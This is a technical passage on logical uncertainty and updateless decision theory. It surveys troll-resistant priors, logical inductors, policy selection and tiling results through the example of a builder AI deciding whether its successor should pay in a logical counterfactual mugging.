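The simplest version, due mainly to Garrabrant, uses an agent that conditions directly on theorems. Suppose it gives "digit N is odd" a probability of one half. The manipulator, or troll, finds a theorem t that the agent would consider only 50% likely if the digit were odd. The agent's weights are then:

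| Case | Before | After the troll's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, and t is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odd, and t is false | 0.25 | 0 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The troll proves "if digit N is odd, then t" rather than t itself. This is a theorem because t is one. It rules out the middle row, where the digit is odd and t is false, and leaves the even cases alone. The probability of an odd digit falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. The troll can then do the same with another theorem. Each such proof at least halves the odds of an odd digit, so after seven the probability is at most 1/129, too low for an agent to pay Omega. To raise it again, the troll proves theorems of the form "if digit N is even, then ...".

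A suitable t always exists. If the agent gave every theorem a probability above one half and every disprovable sentence a probability of one half or less, a program could use those probabilities to tell theorems from disprovable sentences, which no program can do. So the agent must give some theorem at most one half or some disprovable sentence more than one half. In the second case, the negation of that sentence is a theorem with a probability below one half.

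Conditioning on □t instead of t changes which sentences the troll can attack, but doesn't stop it. For some sentences that PA can't settle, the troll can keep the agent's probabilities swinging forever. The parity of digit N has a proof, so the swings end once the agent sees it, but until then the agent's probability for that parity can be almost anything.

This trick can't stop an updateless successor from paying once the builder has handed down the prior, because the successor doesn't replace it. It can work earlier, while the builder is conditioning the prior on what it knows. Seven true but badly chosen theorems would be enough to make a successor refuse when it would otherwise have paid. The theorems needn't come from an enemy, and Demski's main worry is that an agent's own theorem-prover might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

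*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* shows that an agent whose prior respects GLS can't protect itself by predicting what the troll will show it, even though evidence it already expected wouldn't change its beliefs. The troll goes through all of PA's theorems y in a fixed order and proves "x implies y" for each. To limit the damage, the agent would have to expect the whole series with some positive probability, on the assumption that x might be true. Its random process would then have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory that contains PA, which is impossible for a computable process. So the troll can still manipulate an agent with far more computing power than it has. The agent is safe only if it proves the theorems first, in an order that the troll doesn't influence.

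### Whether the updates were naturalistic after all

Demski then found a problem with his original argument. According to *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, the prior makes the right inference from □E, but an agent planning ahead has to reason about its future self having a proof of E. The prior allows for the future self having a proof even though □E is false. Someone has to add a special connection between the theorem-prover and the agent's beliefs, and the agent wouldn't automatically trust other theorem-provers in the same way, so the updates were "not really" naturalistic.

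In the straight bet, the policy "compute the digit, then accept only if it is odd" is worth $100 only if the successor expects its calculation to match the digit. GLS alone doesn't give the successor that expectation.

Demski also concluded that he had asked for too much. He had required the later beliefs to equal the earlier self's conditional probabilities, but a plan can rely on later beliefs without this. It is enough for the earlier self to defer to them:

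P(φ | the later beliefs are f, and f gives φ probability p) = p.

For example, suppose the builder's prior gives equal probability to the calculation making the successor certain that the digit is odd and making it certain that the digit is even, and defers to the result in both cases. Computing before the straight bet is then worth its full $100. If the prior also contains Omega's rules, paying is worth $4,950. Demski suggests that an updateless agent might need only a very simple prior with little structure beyond this deference, but he doesn't construct one.

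### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Eisenstat's answer, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, goes back to sampling sentences and drops GLS. It requires only that the sentences drawn so far be propositionally consistent, meaning they don't contradict each other under the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. The new idea is to treat the order of the random draws as the order in which the agent will learn things. When the agent learns its fifth theorem, it conditions on that theorem being the fifth sentence drawn, rather than on it appearing somewhere in the sequence.

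However many theorems the troll has shown it, the agent still thinks that the next draw might be "digit N is odd". As long as the earlier sentences don't settle the digit, therefore,

μ(odd) ≤ P(odd) ≤ 1 − μ(not odd),

where μ is the fixed distribution for drawing sentences. The troll can move the probability within these limits but not beyond them.

The agent's beliefs also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. If the theorems never settle a sentence x, the process will almost certainly draw x or its negation before it draws anything outside some large but finite set of sentences. After enough time, the agent has learned all it ever will about how the sentences in this set are related, and theorems about anything else hardly affect the probability of x. The final beliefs depend only on which sentences the agent eventually learns. If it learns every theorem of PA, these beliefs form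 a coherent distribution over complete theories that contain PA.

For Omega's game, the useful part is the lower limit. Suppose μ gives "digit N is odd" a chance of 0.01. At q = 0.01, paying is worth

10,000 × 0.01 − 100 × 0.99 = $1,

so no list of theorems that leaves the digit open can make the builder's prior favour refusing. But the chances in μ add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a chance that large. With a prize of $150 instead of $10,000, q has to exceed 0.4, and μ can guarantee that for two sentences at most. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* makes the general point that for any fixed margin, all but finitely many sentences remain open to swings across nearly the whole range.

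The prior has other drawbacks. Checking propositional consistency can take exponential time. The agent also assumes that its theorems come from a fixed distribution, and never learns otherwise. Even after a troll has shown it a hundred theorems chosen to count against x, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from that distribution.

Neither Eisenstat's construction nor Demski's account of it deals with Omega. The prior leaves both parities open until the agent learns a proof of E, and then gives an odd digit probability 0, so an updateless successor would have to use the prior as it stood before that proof. Whether that earlier prior connects payment with the prize, and the digit with the successor's calculation, depends on the theorems the builder has put in. The guarantee of convergence doesn't help establish these connections, because the prior converges to beliefs that exclude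 an odd digit N.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let such a prior discover more of the structure of mathematics. The process also draws random programs that accept or reject possible continuations of the list of sentences. Programs that reject theorems already on the list drop out, so those that fit real mathematics gain influence. This would also allow uncertainty about long propositional formulas, which Eisenstat's prior treats as settled. But a program can accept a list and later reject both φ and not-φ as the next sentence. Slepnev and Christiano's test for short contradictions failed because of the same kind of dead end. It becomes likely under the prior that such a program's rule will stop applying at some point, even if the rule is good. Appel left this problem open and didn't try the prior on a logical coin.

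### Predicting theorems as a string of bits

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2018) proposed using a standard tool, the universal prior, instead of a new prior. The universal prior predicts strings of bits by combining all possible programs and giving shorter ones more weight. Slepnev numbered the sentences of arithmetic and set bit n to 1 if sentence n is true. Each time a search found a proof or a refutation, he would condition the prior on the corresponding bit, which would shift its predictions for all the other bits. He expected it to pick up patterns among the theorems very quickly.

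Vanessa Kosoy asked which results supported that expectation, and Slepnev retracted the claim. He had assumed that if a hypothesis has a positive prior probability and every observation fits it, its probability must rise to 1, but he gave a counterexample himself. In one theory, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the rest are random, and in the other, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the rest are random. The theories start with equal weights, and every observed bit is 0. The first theory's probability falls to 1/3 after bit 1, returns to 1/2 after bit 2, and keeps alternating between these values forever. Slepnev would have been surprised to see this happen with the universal prior and a computable hypothesis, but he had no proof that it couldn't.

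Wei Dai raised a different objection. A short program can search through all proofs up to an enormous length, such as 10^100, then print 1 for each sentence it has proved, 0 for each it has refuted, and random bits for the rest. This program would predict the theorems perfectly, so after enough of them the prior would put almost all its weight on programs like it. Slepnev replied that if the basic approach worked, one could move on to a prior that favours fast programs.

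Dai's objection suggests how the game would go under Slepnev's proposal, which doesn't mention Omega. Before it is updated on any theorems, the universal prior contains no information about how Omega's program works, so it can't connect paying with the prize. Once it has been updated on enough theorems to make that connection, it may also give high weight to a program that already has the correct value of digit N. The builder needs a prior that includes the connections but not the digit, and this method has no way to separate them.

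### A universal inductor faces the coin

Alex Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* applies a prior of this general type to a logical coin. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that sees no theorems and whose beliefs form a proper probability distribution at every stage. *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a suitable sequence of sentences gives another logical inductor, so one that starts with no axioms becomes an inductor for PA when conditioned on PA. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an advantage over the universal prior. In the limit, a logical inductor gives positive probability to the set of complete theories that contain PA, while the universal prior gives that set zero probability.

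Appel's agent uses the inductor's beliefs in the limit of unlimited computation, conditioned on the first binary digits of pi. Omega picks a much later digit. If that digit is 0, Omega takes $1 from an agent that pays. If it is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid on a 0. The whole expansion of pi has positive probability in the inductor's limit, so once the agent has seen enough of the first digits, it is almost certain of the later one. This certainty lets it bluff by adopting the paying policy only if the digit is 1.

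To defeat the bluff, Omega has to make the agent's reasoning reach a wrong conclusion, and Appel argues this is hard to do cleanly. A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in a market where simple programs called traders bet on sentences. Some traders compute pi by familiar methods, others by encrypted methods or ones nobody has invented, and some check their own work for tampering. Any false digit would have to spread through all of them, and from there to the rest of mathematics.

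Suppose Omega changes only the computations it can recognize, and the digit is really 1. An inductor whose influential traders compute pi in disguised ways will still believe, inside Omega's simulation, that the digit is 1, so it adopts the paying policy there and wins the prize. An inductor whose traders use ordinary methods will believe the digit is 0, refuse to pay and win nothing. Appel considers the problem unfair because the outcome depends on how the agent thinks rather than on what it does. But a successor that always pays would win the prize under either edit. The second inductor loses because it chooses its policy after consulting its beliefs about the digit, and the builder can avoid that by choosing the policy for it.

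A universal inductor in the limit therefore fails the builder's first requirement, because an AI using it as a prior refuses a real request when E holds. The AI would do well at straight bets, since its probability for the correct digit is already close to 1.

Appel also has an example that bears on how much ignorance a prior should keep. Before the game, the agent may look at an extra bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. The payoffs are the same as before, with Omega asking for $1 on a 0 and giving $2 on a 1. An agent that doesn't look should pay, which is worth

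0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

An agent that looks at the extra bit can choose to pay only when that bit is 1. Paying is then worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and refusing in the other half of cases is worth $0, so the average is $0.625. Looking is better if Omega leaves the extra bit unchanged when it imagines its own bit coming out differently. If Omega changes both, the agent should choose its policy without looking.

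For the same reason, the successor should use any mathematics that stays fixed in Omega's prediction, and stay uncertain only about the digit and whatever Omega would change along with it. Appel also concludes that problems like this one are about controlling the predictor's computation, with no need to care about impossible worlds. The builder can accept the advice about which facts to use without accepting that conclusion, because it wants payment only because it doesn't know the digit. An inductor that has run for a short time doesn't know the digit either.

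## Can the successor use an early stage of its own reasoning instead of a fixed prior?

The successor can use an early stage of its own reasoning if that stage already understands Omega's game but can't yet compute digit N. The builder then needs no prior over impossible mathematics. It can give the successor a reasoning process that starts out ignorant, let an early stage of that process choose a program, and let a later stage run the program with everything it has learned. Demski proposed this in 2017. The successor should pay Omega and still use its knowledge of the digit in an ordinary bet on it. However, nobody has a rule for choosing which early stage to use.

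### A market in mathematical sentences

The reasoning process is a logical inductor, a market in which simple programs trade on sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the inductor's probability for the sentence that day. A theorem-prover slowly publishes theorems while the traders look for prices they can profit from. *Logical Induction* requires that no efficient trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits, and gives an algorithm for setting prices that meet this condition. Levine still presents it in 2026 as one answer to logical uncertainty.

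Take one far-off digit of pi for each day, too far out for the traders to compute in time. Suppose that half of these digits are even and that no efficient rule picks out the even ones. The price of "this digit is even" must then approach 50 cents. If it kept falling to 40 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, about half the shares would pay $1, and the trader would gain 10 cents per share on average, forever. (The trader in the proof also limits how many unsettled shares it holds, so it never risks more than a fixed sum.) The price for any single digit eventually goes to $0 or $1, when the theorem-prover reaches it.

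So a mature inductor that can't yet compute digit N should give E a price near one half, like the builder, and later a price near 1, like the successor. But these guarantees apply in the long run, and the paper has only poor bounds on how long that takes. In the first few days the prices can be almost anything.

### No prior to go back to

An ordinary updateless agent decides to pay by consulting its prior. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a 2017 post by Garrabrant, explains that an agent built on a logical inductor can't do this, because its later beliefs don't come from updating one original distribution on evidence. Universal inductors were an attempt to supply such a distribution, but according to the post they don't work for this purpose.

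Garrabrant's example involves a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor thinks it would take the $5 on a 0. The best policy is to take $10 on a 1 and $5 on a 0, which is worth

0.5 × ($10 + $100) + 0.5 × $5 = $57.50.

But an agent that knows the bit is 0 gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes the $10. The predictor expects this, and the agent ends up with $10 whatever the bit is. Garrabrant compares the behaviour this agent lacks to poker, and to people who accept a social disadvantage to hide whether they know a secret.

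His other obstacle is that the inductor can undervalue acts the agent doesn't take. To value an act, the inductor uses bets that count only if the agent takes it. If the agent avoids the $10 bill, every bet on what would happen if it took the bill is void, so a rich trader can drive down the bill's apparent value without ever losing money. One remedy is to make the agent explore by choosing each act at random now and then, which settles some of these bets. But a predictor can't foresee a random choice, so exploring doesn't show the agent what it would earn by making the same choice predictably.

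In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski argues that solving the problem of untaken acts would not also solve the problem of the secret bit. Even a fully trustworthy theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't imply that paying $100 on an even digit might make the digit odd. Demski proposes placing the game in a sequence of games on consecutive digits of pi. The agent calculates the average that each strategy on a finite list would have earned so far, and changes strategy only when another one is ahead by more than a fixed margin.

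The first ten decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which three are even. Over these ten games, an agent that always pays when asked would average

(7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100) / 10 = $6,970,

while an agent that refuses gets nothing. Demski proves that if the averages settle down and early mistakes wash out, the agent's long-run average comes within the margin of the best strategy's.

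However, the result depends on the sequence. If it contains only the even digits 4, 2 and 6, paying loses $100 on average, even though the agent faces the same request in each of those three games as before. Demski says the sequence seems to play the role of a prior. In the comments, he describes the method as pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. The builder would have to choose a sequence instead of a prior, and Demski knows of no standard sequence.

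### Letting an early stage choose the program

Later that year, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski used the inductor's own early prices instead. Let m be an early day and n a much later one. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor up to day m.
2. It takes a list of programs, each of which reads the prices of day n and returns an act.
3. It uses the prices of day m to estimate the value of running each program, and chooses the program with the highest value.
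4. It runs the inductor up to day n and does what the chosen program says.

The choice for digit N depends on the price of E on day m. The values below assume that the inductor's prices already reflect Omega's rules.

| Price of E on day m | Value of a program that pays | Program chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | Pays |
| 0.9 | $910 | Pays |
| 0.99 | $1 | Pays |
| 0.999 | −$89.90 | Refuses |

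After day m the inductor may prove E, but the program that pays is already in place. Demski shows that, in general, policy selection converges to paying as long as the coin is too hard to compute at the early stage.

He doesn't discuss the straight bet, but the method should handle it. A suitable program accepts if "digit N is odd" costs more than a third of a dollar on day n. By then the price is near 0, so the program declines. The early stage will choose this program only if it expects the later prices to match the digit. Someone had to add that connection to Demski's 2016 prior, but logical inductors learn, in the long run, to trust their future beliefs over their current ones. An early stage that has learned this values the program at the full $100.

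Most of the useful programs are short and leave the reasoning to the later inductor. One commenter found the idea very close to Dai's UDT2. Demski agreed that his method probably solves no problems that UDT2 wouldn't, but his version is precisely defined, and the choice of m sets how updateless the agent is.

The list of programs has to grow slowly as the inductor matures. If the list is long and the estimates are inaccurate, the market has probably overpriced the program with the highest estimate. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting that the top programs are overpriced, which corrects the estimates. The agent also occasionally picks a program pseudorandomly, so it eventually learns that the $10 bill is worth $10.

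### Too early and too late

An earlier stage can serve as the prior for more digits, because it can't compute even fairly easy ones. But it also understands less about everything else. Demski thinks this trade-off is real, since an agent that accepts deals on easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Here is an invented example with three stages.

| | Very early stage | Middle stage | Late stage |
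|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that digit N is odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Chance of the prize on an odd digit if the agent pays | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of the prize on an odd digit if the agent refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of paying | $2,450 | $4,950 | −$89.90 |
| Value of refusing | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

At a very early stage of its reasoning, the successor is as uncertain about the digit as it should be, but it is just as uncertain about Omega. It sees no connection between paying and the prize, so it keeps the $100. At a late stage, it fully understands Omega but refuses to pay because it has nearly worked out the digit. It pays, as the builder wants, only at a middle stage.

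One reader asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize a mugging. Another reader suggested adding layers, so that a very early stage decides how an early stage should choose the program. Someone pointed out in reply that this gives more protection from unwanted knowledge but also leads the very early stage to make more silly decisions. The same person called the problem unsolvable in general, because knowing when to stop requires knowing which information one wants to use. A critic of open-minded UDT had made a similar argument.

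The builder also has to control what goes into the early stage. Omega asks for money only if E holds, so an inductor that has already received the request can infer E without calculating it directly. Demski describes a similar problem with an agent whose creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. If the early stage contains axioms about the agent, the agent may infer at that stage that it exists, and then it has no reason to choose a program that plants flowers.

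Another difficulty is that the agent may not know that the digit is hard. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* worked this out for agents that search for proofs. The agent searches short proofs, Omega searches medium ones, and settling the digit takes a long one. If the digit is odd, Omega pays when it finds a proof that "if E holds, the agent pays". The agent adds up what each act earns over the two parities:

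1. A short proof shows that paying earns $10,000 − $100 = $9,900.
2. Refusing could look better only if Omega also rewarded an agent that refuses, which would make it worth $10,000.
3. For that, Omega would need a medium proof that the agent pays if E holds. But it can also prove, by simulating the agent, that the agent refuses. Together these would give a medium proof that E is false.
4. The digit is too hard for any such proof, so the agent pays.

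The fourth step uses a fact the agent doesn't have. As far as it can tell, a medium proof that the digit is odd might exist, and Omega would then reward everyone, since a false premise implies anything. To rule this out, the agent would need a short proof that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, and no such proof exists. The agent pays only because it never finds out what refusing would earn.

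Demski answered that an inductor could guess from experience, or from assumptions about cryptography, that a digit is hard. In the $10,000 game a very weak guess is enough. Let c be the probability that, if the digit is odd, Omega can prove it and so rewards everyone. At even odds, paying beats refusing by

0.5 × (1 − c) × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100,

which is positive whenever c is below 99%. With a prize of only $150, c would have to be below one third.

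Moving the choice to an earlier stage doesn't help with every problem. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it through random exploration. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, and the bridge would indeed blow up. By Löb's theorem, this reasoning yields an actual proof, and from then on the agent stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely. A slower-growing early stage only delays this proof. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubted it.

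### Gains for the agent and gains for others

The case for ignoring later knowledge is stronger in some problems, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor is the weaker reasoner, so the agent can compute its prediction. Once the agent knows the prediction, taking both boxes always gets it an extra $1,000. So it takes both, the predictor expects this, and the second box is empty. If an early stage of the agent's reasoning instead chooses a program that leaves the $1,000, the predictor can work out that choice, and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

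*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls this an all-upside case, because the agent that makes the decision also gets the gain. Counterfactual Mugging is a mixed-upside case. Its gain goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so whether the deal is good depends on the prior. Policy selection handles both kinds of case, but Demski suggests treating them separately. An agent might have strong guarantees for all-upside cases and settle for a messier compromise, such as policy selection, for mixed-upside ones.

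A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases, since an agent that sees an empty box can make its own situation impossible by leaving the $1,000. Demski agreed, but replied that leaving the $1,000 rules out worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while paying Omega gambles between worlds. He later wrote that he still used the distinction but hadn't yet gained much by solving the two parts separately.

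Another reader suggested considering how Omega picked its mathematical fact, instead of using an early stage of the agent's reasoning. Demski answered that the agent should judge the deal by its own prior, because a deal that Omega finds attractive may be bad for the agent.

### Forgetting a fact after learning it

The successor might learn the digit and then reason as if it hadn't, instead of fixing a program early. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. The agent draws a graph of which logical facts depend on which others. To evaluate an act, it forgets every fact that depends on the act, cuts the links from whatever determines the act, and works out what follows.

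This makes the agent pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The traveller is already in town, but that depends on whether their algorithm pays. After forgetting that they are in town, the traveller compares 999 for paying (a rescue worth 1,000 minus a payment of 1) with 0 for not paying.

It is harder to forget a mathematical fact while remembering how it connects to others. The post suggests going back to a saved earlier state, erasing the arguments that led to the fact, or, with a logical inductor, returning to an earlier day. It also discusses defining two facts as connected if the shortest arguments for them share structure, which requires no forgetting.

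The successor still refuses to pay Omega. The parity of digit N doesn't depend on whether the successor pays, so the successor still remembers E when it evaluates the payment. The post acknowledges that its version of the theory pays in this game only with a separate commitment to be logically updateless. The builder could tell the successor to forget the digit too, but returning to an earlier day would also remove whatever else the inductor had learned since. The builder would also have to decide again how far back to go.

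### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant explains why the logical case is so much harder than the original. "Robust delegation" is Demski and Garrabrant's term for the problem an agent faces when it makes a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. Both agents have all the power, the first because it decides what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

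With an ordinary coin, the agent reasons as well at the start as it ever will, so it can list what to do on each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. With logical uncertainty, the later selves also learn mathematics that the first agent can't foresee. The first agent can't list an act for every state of mathematical knowledge, so it has to choose a complicated program and let it run. Garrabrant describes a logically updateless agent as deferring to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand, rather than to a simple, understood policy as an agent that is updateless about observations does.

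The builder completely understands the one-line policy "Pay when Omega asks". But it also wants a successor that can handle deals the builder can't foresee, and for those the builder must rely on reasoning it can't check. Garrabrant argues that a stable agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for its early self to understand, and that its powerful later self must keep working on behalf of that centre. In policy selection, that centre is the program chosen on day m. The drawback is that the program can't be changed later. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be consistent over time, but he doubts that his method will lead to one.

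### When an agent would keep its own decision rule

In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would keep its own decision procedure. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched proofs of three such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They call a property "tiling" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it.

One theorem shows that an agent using UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The theorem assumes that what a policy earns depends only on outward behaviour, an assumption Demski had said any such theorem would need. Any policy that includes rewriting oneself then has a counterpart that behaves identically without the rewriting and earns the same. The proof works for any prior, so it doesn't help the builder choose one. An agent whose prior gives E probability one half will pay, an agent whose prior gives E probability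 1 will refuse, and neither will strictly prefer to change its rule.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. They want the agent to trust later choices that it can't predict, as a builder must with a more capable successor. UDT 1.0 comes closer, since it chooses each act separately as it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, and afterward remembers the rules but not the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability r, the expected payoff is 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds.

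If we assume that such traps don't occur, UDT 1.0 doesn't want to rewrite itself either, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The third theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones:

- Rewriting a response earns exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and already having that response.
- Each rewrite changes one response and can't force another rewrite.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts will result.
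- It is certain that the best response to one input, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- It expects at least as much from "whatever turns out to be best" as from the act that actually is best.

Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption almost amounts to predicting the later choice after all.

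None of these theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. The paper gives two main reasons. An inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary, so committing to a policy based on them is a bad idea. Ideally, starting with bad beliefs would do little harm, because the agent would use later knowledge wherever that helped.

A version of Counterfactual Mugging shows what this would mean. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and the prize on tails is $100. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If they are ten heads in a row, the probability of another is 11/12, and paying is worth

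1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 ≈ −$0.83.

If Omega's prediction holds the actual results of the practice flips fixed, the agent should use them and refuse to pay. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would do after every possible set of practice flips, the agent should ignore them and always pay, which is worth $45. As with the extra bit in Appel's example, the agent should update on a piece of information exactly when Omega updates on it in making the prediction.

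The paper's other reason is that nobody knows what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. The natural choice is the inductor's complete list of prices. But a sentence stating all of a day's prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day, so it has no price itself. Eisenstat has proposed extending the prices to these long sentences so that each day's change becomes an ordinary update on the new price list. Today's price must then equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, as in the process that adds axioms one at a time.

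This would give the inductor something closer to the prior that Garrabrant found missing, but it isn't enough by itself. An inductor could satisfy Eisenstat's rules by being certain that its prices will never change, and it would assign no value to letting a later stage decide anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would make UDT 1.0 work with mathematical uncertainty, but they haven't proved it.
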